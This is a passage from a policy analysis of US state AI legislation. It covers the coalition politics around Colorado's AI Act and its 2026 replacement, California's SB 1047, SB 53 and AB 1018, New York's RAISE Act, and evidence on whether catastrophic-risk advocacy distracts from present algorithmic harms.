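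They wanted to keep the law's broad coverage, consumer notices, impact assessments, right to an explanation and a human appeal, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They explained these demands in more detail to the state's AI task force in a set of slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*.

The coalition's basic legal complaint was that the law only required companies to take reasonable care. American civil-rights law generally forbids discrimination even by careful companies, and plaintiffs often do not have to prove intent. The coalition therefore wanted to ban the sale and use of discriminatory decision systems outright. Colorado's older civil-rights laws still applied, so a careful company whose program discriminated could still have lost a case under them. But the coalition feared the signal that a softer standard would send, and thought it made little sense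 for software when one biased system could affect millions of people.

The main dispute was again over which systems the law should cover. Industry groups wanted it to apply only when AI was the "controlling factor" in a decision, or wanted a narrower definition of "substantial factor". The coalition pointed to New York City, whose law on automated hiring tools applied only to tools that replaced or dominated human judgment. Researchers had found that employers almost totally ignored that law. Employers could decide for themselves that their tools were not covered, and outsiders rarely knew enough to object.

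BSA's proposals show how far apart the two sides were. In December 2024 BSA marked up a copy of the act, and the Colorado General Assembly published the markup. BSA's version covered only systems designed or substantially modified "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision. That limit would have brought back much of the loophole CDT had described in April. BSA's version also removed developers' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

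The coalition also wanted many smaller changes. It thought the exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees was too generous, especially for a small firm that used AI on large numbers of people. It objected to letting a company refuse an appeal that the company judged was not in the consumer's best interest. It also wanted impact assessments to look for violations of labor, privacy and consumer law, since a system can deprive workers of wages they are owed or target union organizers without discriminating by race or sex.

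The slides ended with a warning that many of the provisions industry wanted to change were compromises that labor and consumer groups had accepted reluctantly. If legislators reopened them, the coalition would push for stricter terms. It had accepted the trade-secret exemption, for instance, but would try to abolish it if companies asked for a wider one.

### EFF on lawsuits and the presumption of reasonable care

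The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had wanted all of SB 1047's safety rules removed, viewed Colorado's law much more favorably. After the legislature first postponed the law, EFF called it "a limited but crucial step forward" and opposed any further delay. EFF's two main criticisms were about enforcement.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wanted ordinary people to be able to sue. It argued that a state agency never has enough staff to pursue every violation and may become too close to the industry it regulates. As evidence, EFF compared Illinois and Texas, which give people similar rights over their biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. It said people in Illinois enjoy those rights far more in practice because they can go to court themselves. The similarity between the two states' rules makes the comparison useful, but EFF gave no figures.

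EFF also criticized the "rebuttable presumption" that a company that followed the law's procedures had used reasonable care. It feared this would make it harder for victims to prove discrimination, and noted that other civil-rights laws generally have no such rule.

That fear was somewhat overstated. The act applied the presumption only to enforcement actions by the attorney general, so a tenant suing under an older housing law would not have faced it directly. A judge might still have been influenced by a statute that treated paperwork as evidence of care. The effect on the attorney general is easier to predict. If a company had completed every assessment and notice while its system continued to discriminate, the state would have had to show why those steps were not enough.

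### Postponement, a lawsuit and a new law

Governor Jared Polis had signed the bill with reservations. According to the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026. They tried in 2025 and failed, which is not very surprising, since each side was ready to reopen the compromises the other favored.

The advocates spent much of 2025 trying to prevent a postponement. In Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*, they asked legislators to refuse any delay, to involve consumer, labor, housing and civil-rights groups in any changes, and to keep those changes narrow. Among other changes, they wanted to close the "narrow procedural task" loophole that Cerkovnik had noticed and drop the presumption of reasonable care. They accused large technology companies and venture capitalists of shifting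 their demands during negotiations while lobbying Congress to block state AI laws. This is the advocates' account, but BSA's markup confirms that industry wanted more than technical corrections.

The advocates lost when Polis called a special session in August 2025 and, on August 28, signed a bill that moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court. Enterprise DNA, a business website, reported that a magistrate judge stayed enforcement on April 27, 2026, and that the US Justice Department joined xAI's side. Enterprise DNA is not a strong source for a court ruling, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also described xAI's case as pending in May.

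Colorado had a new law within weeks. Rodriguez sponsored SB 26-189, which passed its first committee 5–0 on May 5, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, and the 2024 law never took effect. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they were under other pressure too. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, wrote that both the federal government and Polis himself had objected to the breadth of the 2024 law.

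| | April 2024 draft | Law signed in May 2024 | Replacement signed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those specifically made and marketed, or modified, to be a substantial factor in a decision | Those that assist in a decision and could change it | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |

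The replacement law keeps many of the transparency requirements the coalition liked. Companies must still disclose their use of automated systems in consequential decisions and keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. But companies no longer have to look for bias before someone complains. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, developers are now liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to by contract. The attorney general must write rules, which may settle how much influence counts as "material".

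Not all of the coalition's members opposed the bill. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both spoke for it at its first hearing. The ACLU called it "an important step" toward helping people understand how these systems affect them. The ACLU had never fully supported the 2024 bill, and by then the realistic alternative may have been a law the state could not enforce. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) was less favorable and said the bill repealed significant portions of the earlier law and delayed it again.

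As of December 2026, the new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still postpone it.

### Looking for the AI safety organizations

The Center for AI Safety, its Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice had all supported SB 1047. None of them appears in any of these records of the Colorado fight:

- the official list of witnesses at the House committee hearing on May 4, 2024;
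- the two news reports of the Senate hearing on April 24;
- the written testimony to the Senate committee;
- the lobbyists' disclosures collected by FastDemocracy;
- the signatures on the coalition's letter and the slides for the task force.

No other organization known mainly for its work on catastrophic risk appears in them either. The one possible exception is the students at the Senate hearing. They could have belonged to Encode Justice, which was a youth organization, but neither news report names their group. Rodriguez did not expect them, which suggests that no organization had arranged their visit with his office.

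Only critics of the bill mentioned AI safety in the written testimony. TechNet, a network of technology executives, cited the new US AI Safety Institute as evidence that AI already had guardrails. Cerkovnik mentioned California's frontier bill approvingly because it would create a public computing cluster and a specialized regulator, and he thought Colorado should consider both.

These records would not include any separate letters to the House committee or private talks with legislators. But large organizations that care about a bill usually leave some public trace, so it is fair to describe AI safety groups as nearly absent from the 2024 fight. There is no sign that they joined later. Consumer Reports described the 2025 campaign against delay as the work of consumer, worker, housing and civil-rights groups, and the best-known supporters of the 2026 bill were the ACLU and the Chamber of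 Commerce. The evidence for 2026 is thinner because it comes from a few news reports rather than a full witness list.

### Why they stayed away

The simplest explanation is that the law did not concern catastrophic risk. The AI companies' behavior fits this explanation. Anthropic had negotiated over SB 1047 and OpenAI had opposed it, but neither is in FastDemocracy's list of lobbying clients, which includes a landscapers' association and the alarm company ADT.

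This explanation is less complete for the April draft, which had a section on general-purpose models, the broad category that includes frontier models. The section would have required developers to document how they trained and tested such a model, and to tell companies that built on it what it could and could not do. BSA asked the committee to delete the section because it regulated a technology instead of particular uses. Andrew Ng later made a similar objection to SB 1047. The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, complained that developers would have to reveal "key design choices" to their customers.

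The official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), does not mention the section. Its duties were mild and did not include testing for dangerous abilities. But documenting how developers test their most general models was close to what AI safety organizations were asking for in California, yet none of them seems to have defended the section.

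AI safety groups may have been too busy with SB 1047 to take part. The Colorado bill went through the legislature between SB 1047's first committee hearing on April 2 and its Senate vote on May 21. An organization with a few policy staff in Sacramento and Washington could easily have missed a bill that passed both houses within four weeks of its introduction. This explanation is plausible, but the dates are only circumstantial evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why no AI safety group signed the coalition's letter months later, when SB 1047 was dead and adding a name would have taken little work.

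A lack of local ties is a weaker explanation, because seven of the letter's 13 signatories were national organizations, and CDT sent the Senate committee detailed testimony two weeks after Rodriguez introduced the bill. The coalition may never have asked AI safety groups to sign, since organizers usually take such letters first to allies they already know. There is no direct evidence either way.

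The absence of AI safety organizations from the Colorado records does not alone prove that they considered discrimination unimportant, and none of them seems to have said so about Colorado. The NAACP, which clearly cares about discrimination, is also missing from those records. Encode Justice is the hardest case to explain, because it started out fighting biased algorithms in the criminal courts. When Sunny Gandhi listed the group's other work in August 2024, he mentioned sexual deepfakes, civil liberties and war, but not hiring or lending. The group had probably changed its priorities, which does not mean it had decided that bias was unimportant.

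### A partial mirror of California

None of the coalition's 13 members registered support for SB 1047, and no AI safety organization signed the coalition's letter. The clearest comparison is the ACLU, whose Colorado affiliate testified on SB 24-205 in both chambers and kept working on the issue for two years. The ACLU does not appear on SB 1047's April or October lists. Organizations in both states mostly worked on harms they already knew.

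SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and several unions supported SB 1047 even though it did little about their usual concerns. No AI safety organization is known to have made a similar move to support Colorado's bill. This is partly because SB 1047 was before the legislature or the governor for nearly eight months, during which its sponsors recruited allies and publicized each endorsement. Colorado's bill passed in four weeks, too quickly for anyone to organize a comparable campaign, and the groups most likely to support it spent most of that time opposing it or asking for changes.

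EFF argued that SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms, and Evelina Ayrapetyan complained about the publicity it received. No AI safety organization seems to have made the reverse complaint about Colorado's law, that the state was wasting time on bias while more dangerous systems went unregulated.

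## Does work on catastrophic risk take attention and resources from present harms?

EFF wrote that a focus on catastrophe pulled attention away from present harms, which is a factual claim. It could be true of the public, journalists and researchers, funders, or legislators without being true of all of them. For example, voters can worry about two dangers at once without neglecting either, but legislators have a limited number of days in session to work on both.

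### Public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from three survey experiments by two political scientists in Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across topics.

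Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument applied to individuals, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

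| Rating of immediate harms | February study | May study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the first, +0.18, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The one negative estimate, a drop of 0.42 in May, just missed significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). It deserves some weight because it is the largest effect in the table and the one the critics would have predicted. But the larger June study repeated the question, and its estimate is precise enough to make a real drop of that size unlikely. In June, participants in every group also thought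 that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The experiments are limited as evidence about SB 1047. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the California debate went on for months. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly without giving anything up, while a legislator who spends a week seeking votes for one bill can't spend that week on another. Some participants also ranked the harms, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's test of the distraction argument uses only the ratings. Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

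A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, was less careful, citing the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, gives a better reading. It concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

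Warnings of extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They thought that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilize people for long. Several of the researchers work for organizations that run or advise public campaigns, so they had a practical interest in which messages work, but no obvious reason to favor this answer.

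### Searches, headlines and summits

By two measures, attention to present harms rose after warnings of extinction filled the news in the spring of 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright increased compared with the months just after ChatGPT's launch. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, all prominent critics of the industry, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

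This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. A simple statistical model that allows for general interest in AI gives more mixed results. In weeks when people searched more for existential risk, they also searched more for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organization, but less for copyright and slightly less for "AI ethics". There is no clear effect for most of the other topics. The model also assumes that no outside event affected searches for several of these topics at once, which is implausible in a year with so much AI news.

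Governments also divided their attention between catastrophic risks and present harms in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November focused on catastrophe. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers, and the other was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms, but Vice President Kamala Harris used the occasion to talk about those harms. In a passage that Ayrapetyan quoted, Harris asked about a senior who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?"

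CalMatters (2024) reported that SB 1047 had received more attention than any other California AI bill that year, and Newsom said it had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). At least one leading fairness scholar applied the distraction argument to the bill itself. Alex Hanna, the DAIR research director who had co-written the *Scientific American* article on AI hype, said in KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* that the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason" and showed that legislators were too concerned with existential risk and not enough with discrimination.

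As alternatives, Hanna wanted legislators to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, and to set standards for potentially discriminatory technology that contractors use. But a bill can get most of the headlines without reducing coverage of other bills. Nobody has measured whether, without SB 1047, reporters would have written more about hiring software or less about AI legislation altogether.

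Scholars still make the broader argument. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026) compares fear of AI catastrophe with earlier moral panics, such as the one over teenagers' "sexting", which overshadowed more serious concerns about privacy and consent. It argues that stories of catastrophe now obscure strain on the power grid, exploited workers and invasive surveillance. The comparison makes it plausible that fear of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, but its evidence is about sexting and the early internet.

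### Money and staff

Funders of work on present harms did not pull back after the 2023 warnings about catastrophic risk. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On November 1, 2023, as the British summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects but gave no timetable. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the August figures don't rule out a slower shift.

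AI safety organizations could draw on larger sums than fairness researchers could. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. Fairness scholars have reason to resent the difference, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have received the money. Open Philanthropy's other large causes included global health, pandemic prevention and the welfare of farm animals. If its spending on AI safety took money from anything, it was more likely from these causes than from research on biased hiring software.

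People's time is harder to trace. The clearest known case of effort moving from present harms to catastrophic risk is Encode Justice, which went from working on court algorithms to working on SB 1047. Its young volunteers and small staff could have spent that time on AB 2930, the California bill against algorithmic discrimination. The loss was probably modest, since unions, privacy groups and human-rights groups were already working on such legislation.

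### What California passed in 2024

For SB 1047, the most important version of this argument is that a bill on catastrophic risk takes legislators' time away from bills on present harms. California's 2024 session is a fair test of this claim, because if it is true, few bills on present harms should have passed that year.

Published counts of the session's AI bills differ because people disagreed about what counted as an AI bill. In mid-September Newsom said he had signed five and had 38 more on his desk, according to *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024). Manatt's *California Privacy and AI Roundup* gives about the same number for privacy and AI bills together, so Newsom was probably counting both. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* puts the number of AI bills that reached him at about two dozen. Newsom's own announcement,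 *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024), gives a total of 17 signed bills but lists 18. MultiState's list of 18 nearly matches it but includes a law on robocalls in place of one on privacy.

The governor's list breaks down as follows.

| Subject | Laws signed | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images | 4 | Create or widen crimes; require platforms to remove images |
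| Election deepfakes | 3 | Require labels, disclosure or removal |
| Performers' digital replicas | 2 | Require consent and proper contracts |
| Health care | 2 | Require disclosure to patients; restrict insurers' use of AI to decide on treatment |
| Transparency | 2 | Require summaries of training data and tools to detect AI content |
| Privacy | 1 | Clarifies that personal information can be in an AI system |
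| Education | 2 | Plan for AI in schools and in the curriculum |
| Definitions and state government | 2 | Define AI; govern the state's own use of it |

At least 11 of the 18 bills dealt with harms people were already suffering. Only one, SB 896, addressed catastrophic risk. It was mostly about state agencies' use of AI, but it also required the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats to critical infrastructure, including some that could cause mass casualties. The legislature therefore passed many bills on present harms in the same year it passed SB 1047.

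The list has much less on discrimination. The closest thing to a law on consequential decisions was SB 1120, which requires a health insurer's software to consider the individual patient's medical history and bars it from replacing a health care provider's judgment. Nothing on the list covers hiring, lending or housing. The legislature found time to pass two other bills, but Newsom vetoed both. SB 892, which came close to Hanna's second request, would have set standards for automated decision systems that the state buys, based partly on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. SB 1220 would have stopped state and local agencies from contracting with call centers that used AI to eliminate jobs.

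### Why the discrimination bill failed

If SB 1047 crowded out any bill, AB 2930 is the most likely one. Its original text required impact assessments and made discriminatory AI illegal, with a fine of $25,000 for each violation. The two bills advanced at a similar pace. AB 2930 passed the Assembly on May 21, 2024, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2930*, the same day that SB 1047 passed the Senate. AB 2930 also got a Senate hearing on July 2, for which the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote the analysis *Automated decision tools* (2024).

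Then it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money. In August, the committee amended the bill to cover only employment. The amendments dropped education, criminal justice and voting, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. SB 1047 was before the Assembly's appropriations committee at the time, so the two bills were not competing for the same committee's attention.

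The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew the narrowed bill. State regulators were already drafting rules on AI in employment, KQED reported, so it would have added little. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that she dropped it about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on August 31. Both houses had finished work on SB 1047 two days earlier.

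Industry lobbying explains this better than competition from SB 1047. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, and nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug maker Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. A rule on automated decisions affects almost any large business, not just the handful of AI developers that SB 1047 applied to.

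Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harm to children had no connection to frontier models, but it met the same fate. Every vote on it had been unanimous until the Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove, in line with Meta's recommendations. Lowenthal then shelved the bill. In Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, he said opponents had deliberately targeted the Senate's appropriations process.

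California's other attempts to pass such a law also suggest that SB 1047 was not the main obstacle. Bauer-Kahan's first version, AB 331, stalled in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that she held back her third, AB 1018, in September 2025 over the technology industry's concerns. The 2025 failure is weaker evidence, because Wiener's successor bill on frontier models was also before the legislature that year.

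The people with the most reason to blame SB 1047 for AB 2930's failure did not do so in their comments to reporters. Bauer-Kahan talked about the committee's changes and promised a stronger bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, told Pluribus News she was "astonished" at how the AI hype machine had descended on SB 1047. She complained of "gaping holes" in California's AI rules after AB 2930 failed, but called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's office in San Francisco, saw the two bills as parts of one program. He told CalMatters that AB 2930, SB 1047 and AB 3211, a bill on labeling AI-generated content, would together do most of what the EU's AI Act does.

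AB 3211 is a better example of a bill that ran out of time. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, but the Senate never took it up for a final vote. This shows that floor time was scarce, but nothing connects the bill's failure to SB 1047, which needed only one more Senate vote in the last week.

SB 1047 may have hurt AB 2930 in ways that voting records would not show. Some legislators may have been unwilling to defy the technology industry twice in a month and backed only SB 1047. Party leaders may have fought harder for SB 1047 because it was in the news. These suspicions are reasonable, and interviews with legislators might confirm them, but so far there is no direct evidence that SB 1047 deprived AB 2930 of a vote or a hearing.

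### Whether SB 1047 helped the other bills

SB 1047 could also have helped other AI bills by drawing the industry's opposition away from them, and some reporting fits this idea. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that none of the session's dozens of AI bills had drawn more disdain from technology companies and investors than SB 1047. In August, KQED wrote that lawmakers were optimistic about six other AI bills that had faced far less backlash. AB 2930 was among the bills awaiting action then, and the optimism about it proved mistaken.

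The lobbying record makes it less convincing that SB 1047 protected other AI bills by drawing business opposition away from them. CalChamber's end-of-session report (2024) listed a position on each of its priority bills, so SB 1047 had plainly not kept the group from following the others. CalChamber dropped its opposition to AB 2013, on training data, after legislators cut the required disclosures to high-level summaries. It also dropped its opposition to SB 942, on detecting AI content, after they softened the technical demands. It supported the bill on AI-generated child pornography. Newsom signed at least four AI bills that CalChamber still opposed, including both replica bills, but SB 1047 did not protect AB 2930, the bill that most needed protection. Most of the successful bills were narrow, popular or already acceptable to business, which is enough to explain why they passed.

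Newsom might also have signed the smaller bills to make the veto easier to defend, as some of SB 1047's celebrity supporters suspected. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* similarly charged that he had signed several less important bills to "appear strong on AI". Within days, a federal judge blocked one of those bills, on election deepfakes, as a probable violation of the First Amendment.

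Newsom certainly used the signed bills this way. His office announced the veto and listed the new laws in the same press release, calling the laws the most comprehensive package in the nation. But that doesn't show he would have vetoed any of them otherwise. By MultiState's count, he signed 18 AI bills and vetoed five. Excluding SB 1047, he vetoed four of 22, or 18 percent, about the same rate that CalMatters (2024) reported for all bills passed in the session's final days. The numbers are small, but he does not appear to have been unusually generous to AI bills. A governor looking for cover would also have had good reason to sign SB 892, which borrowed from the AI Bill of Rights, but Newsom vetoed it.

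If the celebrities were right about Newsom, the critics had the distraction backward, because laws on deepfakes and replicas eased the political pressure on him before he vetoed a law on catastrophic risk. But when Newsom signed the replica bills on September 17, The Verge's *California governor Newsom signs AI digital replica bills* suggested that they might bode well for SB 1047.

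## Whether rights groups and AI safety groups could work together after the veto

Several civil-rights, privacy and labor groups that had registered no position on SB 1047 registered support in 2025 for SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator. This suggests that they did not reject laws on catastrophic risk in principle. Other groups took no position on the later bills either. By September 2026, a few national consumer groups were warning Congress that AI might threaten humanity's survival. AI safety organizations moved much less toward the rights groups' concerns.

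### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* described SB 53 as a more limited version of the vetoed bill, but still the first AI safety law of its kind in the country.

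Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" in their September analysis. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must summarize those assessments whenever it releases a new model. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or require a way to shut one down. It drops SB 1047's independent audits, its Board of Frontier Models and its identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. It keeps CalCompute, still without a budget, and the whistleblower protections, which no longer extend to contractors.

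The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. In one respect, though, enforcement starts earlier than under SB 1047's final text. The state can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, even if no one has been hurt.

### SB 53's new supporters

The table compares SB 1047's final list of registered supporters with the list for SB 53's Assembly hearing on September 11, 2025. Encode Justice appears on the later list under three names but counts only once in the table. A few organizations are hard to classify, so the categories are approximate.

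| Type of supporter | SB 1047, October 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | 15 | 15 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 8 |
| Unions | 1 | 3 |
| Youth, children's and parents' groups | 1 | 14 |
| Privacy, consumer and corporate-accountability groups | 2 | 9 |
| Others | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **43** | **54** |

The increase in unions is smaller than it looks. SEIU California and the California Federation of Labor Unions joined the ironworkers on SB 53's list of supporters, but both had backed SB 1047 in 2024 without appearing on its final list. The growth among privacy and accountability groups is more informative. Oakland Privacy had supported SB 1047 only if it was amended, but supported SB 53 outright. That decision was probably easier because SB 53 lacked the rule on customer records that had troubled EFF, another privacy advocate. TechEquity Action and Common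 Sense Media, which had taken no registered position on SB 1047, also supported SB 53.

The Transparency Coalition also supported SB 53. Its founders had complained in 2024 that lobbyists had turned SB 1047 into a lapdog, and SB 53 required even less of developers. But the coalition campaigns for disclosure, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law.

The list does not include the ACLU, the NAACP, EFF, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology or Consumer Reports. It also omits SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which had both urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. These absences are hard to interpret. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, is missing too, and its absence doesn't suggest that it had lost interest in catastrophic risk. Another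 AI safety organization, the Secure AI Project, had joined Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor.

Many of the new supporters gave their reasons in a letter to Newsom on September 24. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* named three of the 23 signatories: the Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns for online privacy; the Center for AI and Digital Policy; and Tech Oversight California, which wants stricter regulation of large technology companies. Encode and Design It For Us, a youth group concerned with online safety, headed the list, and most of the others work on children's safety or mental health.

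The signatories mainly argued, as parents' and women's groups had for SB 1047, that lawmakers had acted too late on social media and that the bill would keep them from being "caught off guard" again, this time through SB 53. They added that the companies behind social media were putting their most advanced AI into services that millions of young people already used. They also thought that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research in 2021, might have come forward years earlier if a similar law had protected them.

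The point about whistleblowers is good, because outsiders learned much of what they know about social media companies from former employees. As with SB 1047, the comparison is a weaker defense of the other provisions, because SB 53 covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The letter did not mention discrimination, so it is evidence of an alliance between AI safety and child-safety groups more than of one with the civil-rights movement.

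Anthropic, which had negotiated over SB 1047, also registered support for SB 53. It told the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." The company said it and other leading developers already followed most of the required practices, and a law would stop competitors from abandoning them to save time.

SB 53 was also much safer to support. SB 1047's final list had 159 opponents, while SB 53's had nine, including four that would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. A small organization with other business before the legislature risked little by supporting it. The coalition therefore grew as the bill became weaker and less controversial, so it is hard to tell how many of the new members would have supported another bill as strict as SB 1047. Their support does show that they had no objection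 in principle to a law on catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53 in some ways. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

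New York does not publish lists of supporters as California's committees do, so the coalition behind its bill is harder to count. The most visible outside campaigners came from the same child-safety networks. In December 2025, more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes, in a letter organized by ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project. Hochul signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The ACLU and the NAACP do not seem to have played a prominent part.

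### AI safety groups and AB 1018

AB 1018 was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's third attempt at a California law on automated decisions. It would have required companies to assess automated decision systems for bias, tell people when one had helped make a consequential decision about them, and let them appeal. The bill was before the legislature from early 2025 until the end of August 2026, so AI safety groups had far more time to take a position than the four weeks they had in Colorado.

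The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 57 supporters of AB 1018 as of September 8, 2025, and none was an AI safety organization. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill. Many of the other supporters were civil-rights and legal-aid groups that had taken no visible part in the debate over SB 1047, such as Equal Rights Advocates, Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area. The list also included EPIC, Consumer Reports and the California chapter of the National Organization for Women. It did not include the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research or the Secure AI Project, which all supported SB 53 that month. Encode Justice was also absent, although it grew out of the campaign against biased court algorithms. An earlier Assembly list, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1018*, has no AI safety groups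 either.

Eight organizations registered support for both SB 53 and AB 1018:

- SEIU California
- the California Federation of Labor Unions
- TechEquity Action
- Common Sense Media
- Economic Security California Action
- Oakland Privacy
- Tech Oversight, which appears under slightly different names
- the Transparency Coalition, which is on the earlier Assembly list for AB 1018 but not the September one

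Economic Security California Action is the clearest example of a group that worked on both agendas. It sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and its director, Teri Olle, signed a joint letter supporting AB 1018 in April 2025. But it specializes in economic power, and none of the letter's other seven signers is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk.

The bills' opponents were more consistent. Eight of the nine organizations that opposed SB 53 or demanded amendments also opposed AB 1018, including the state chamber of commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Legislators also moved easily between the two agendas. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the committee that Bauer-Kahan chaired approved SB 53 10–0 in July.

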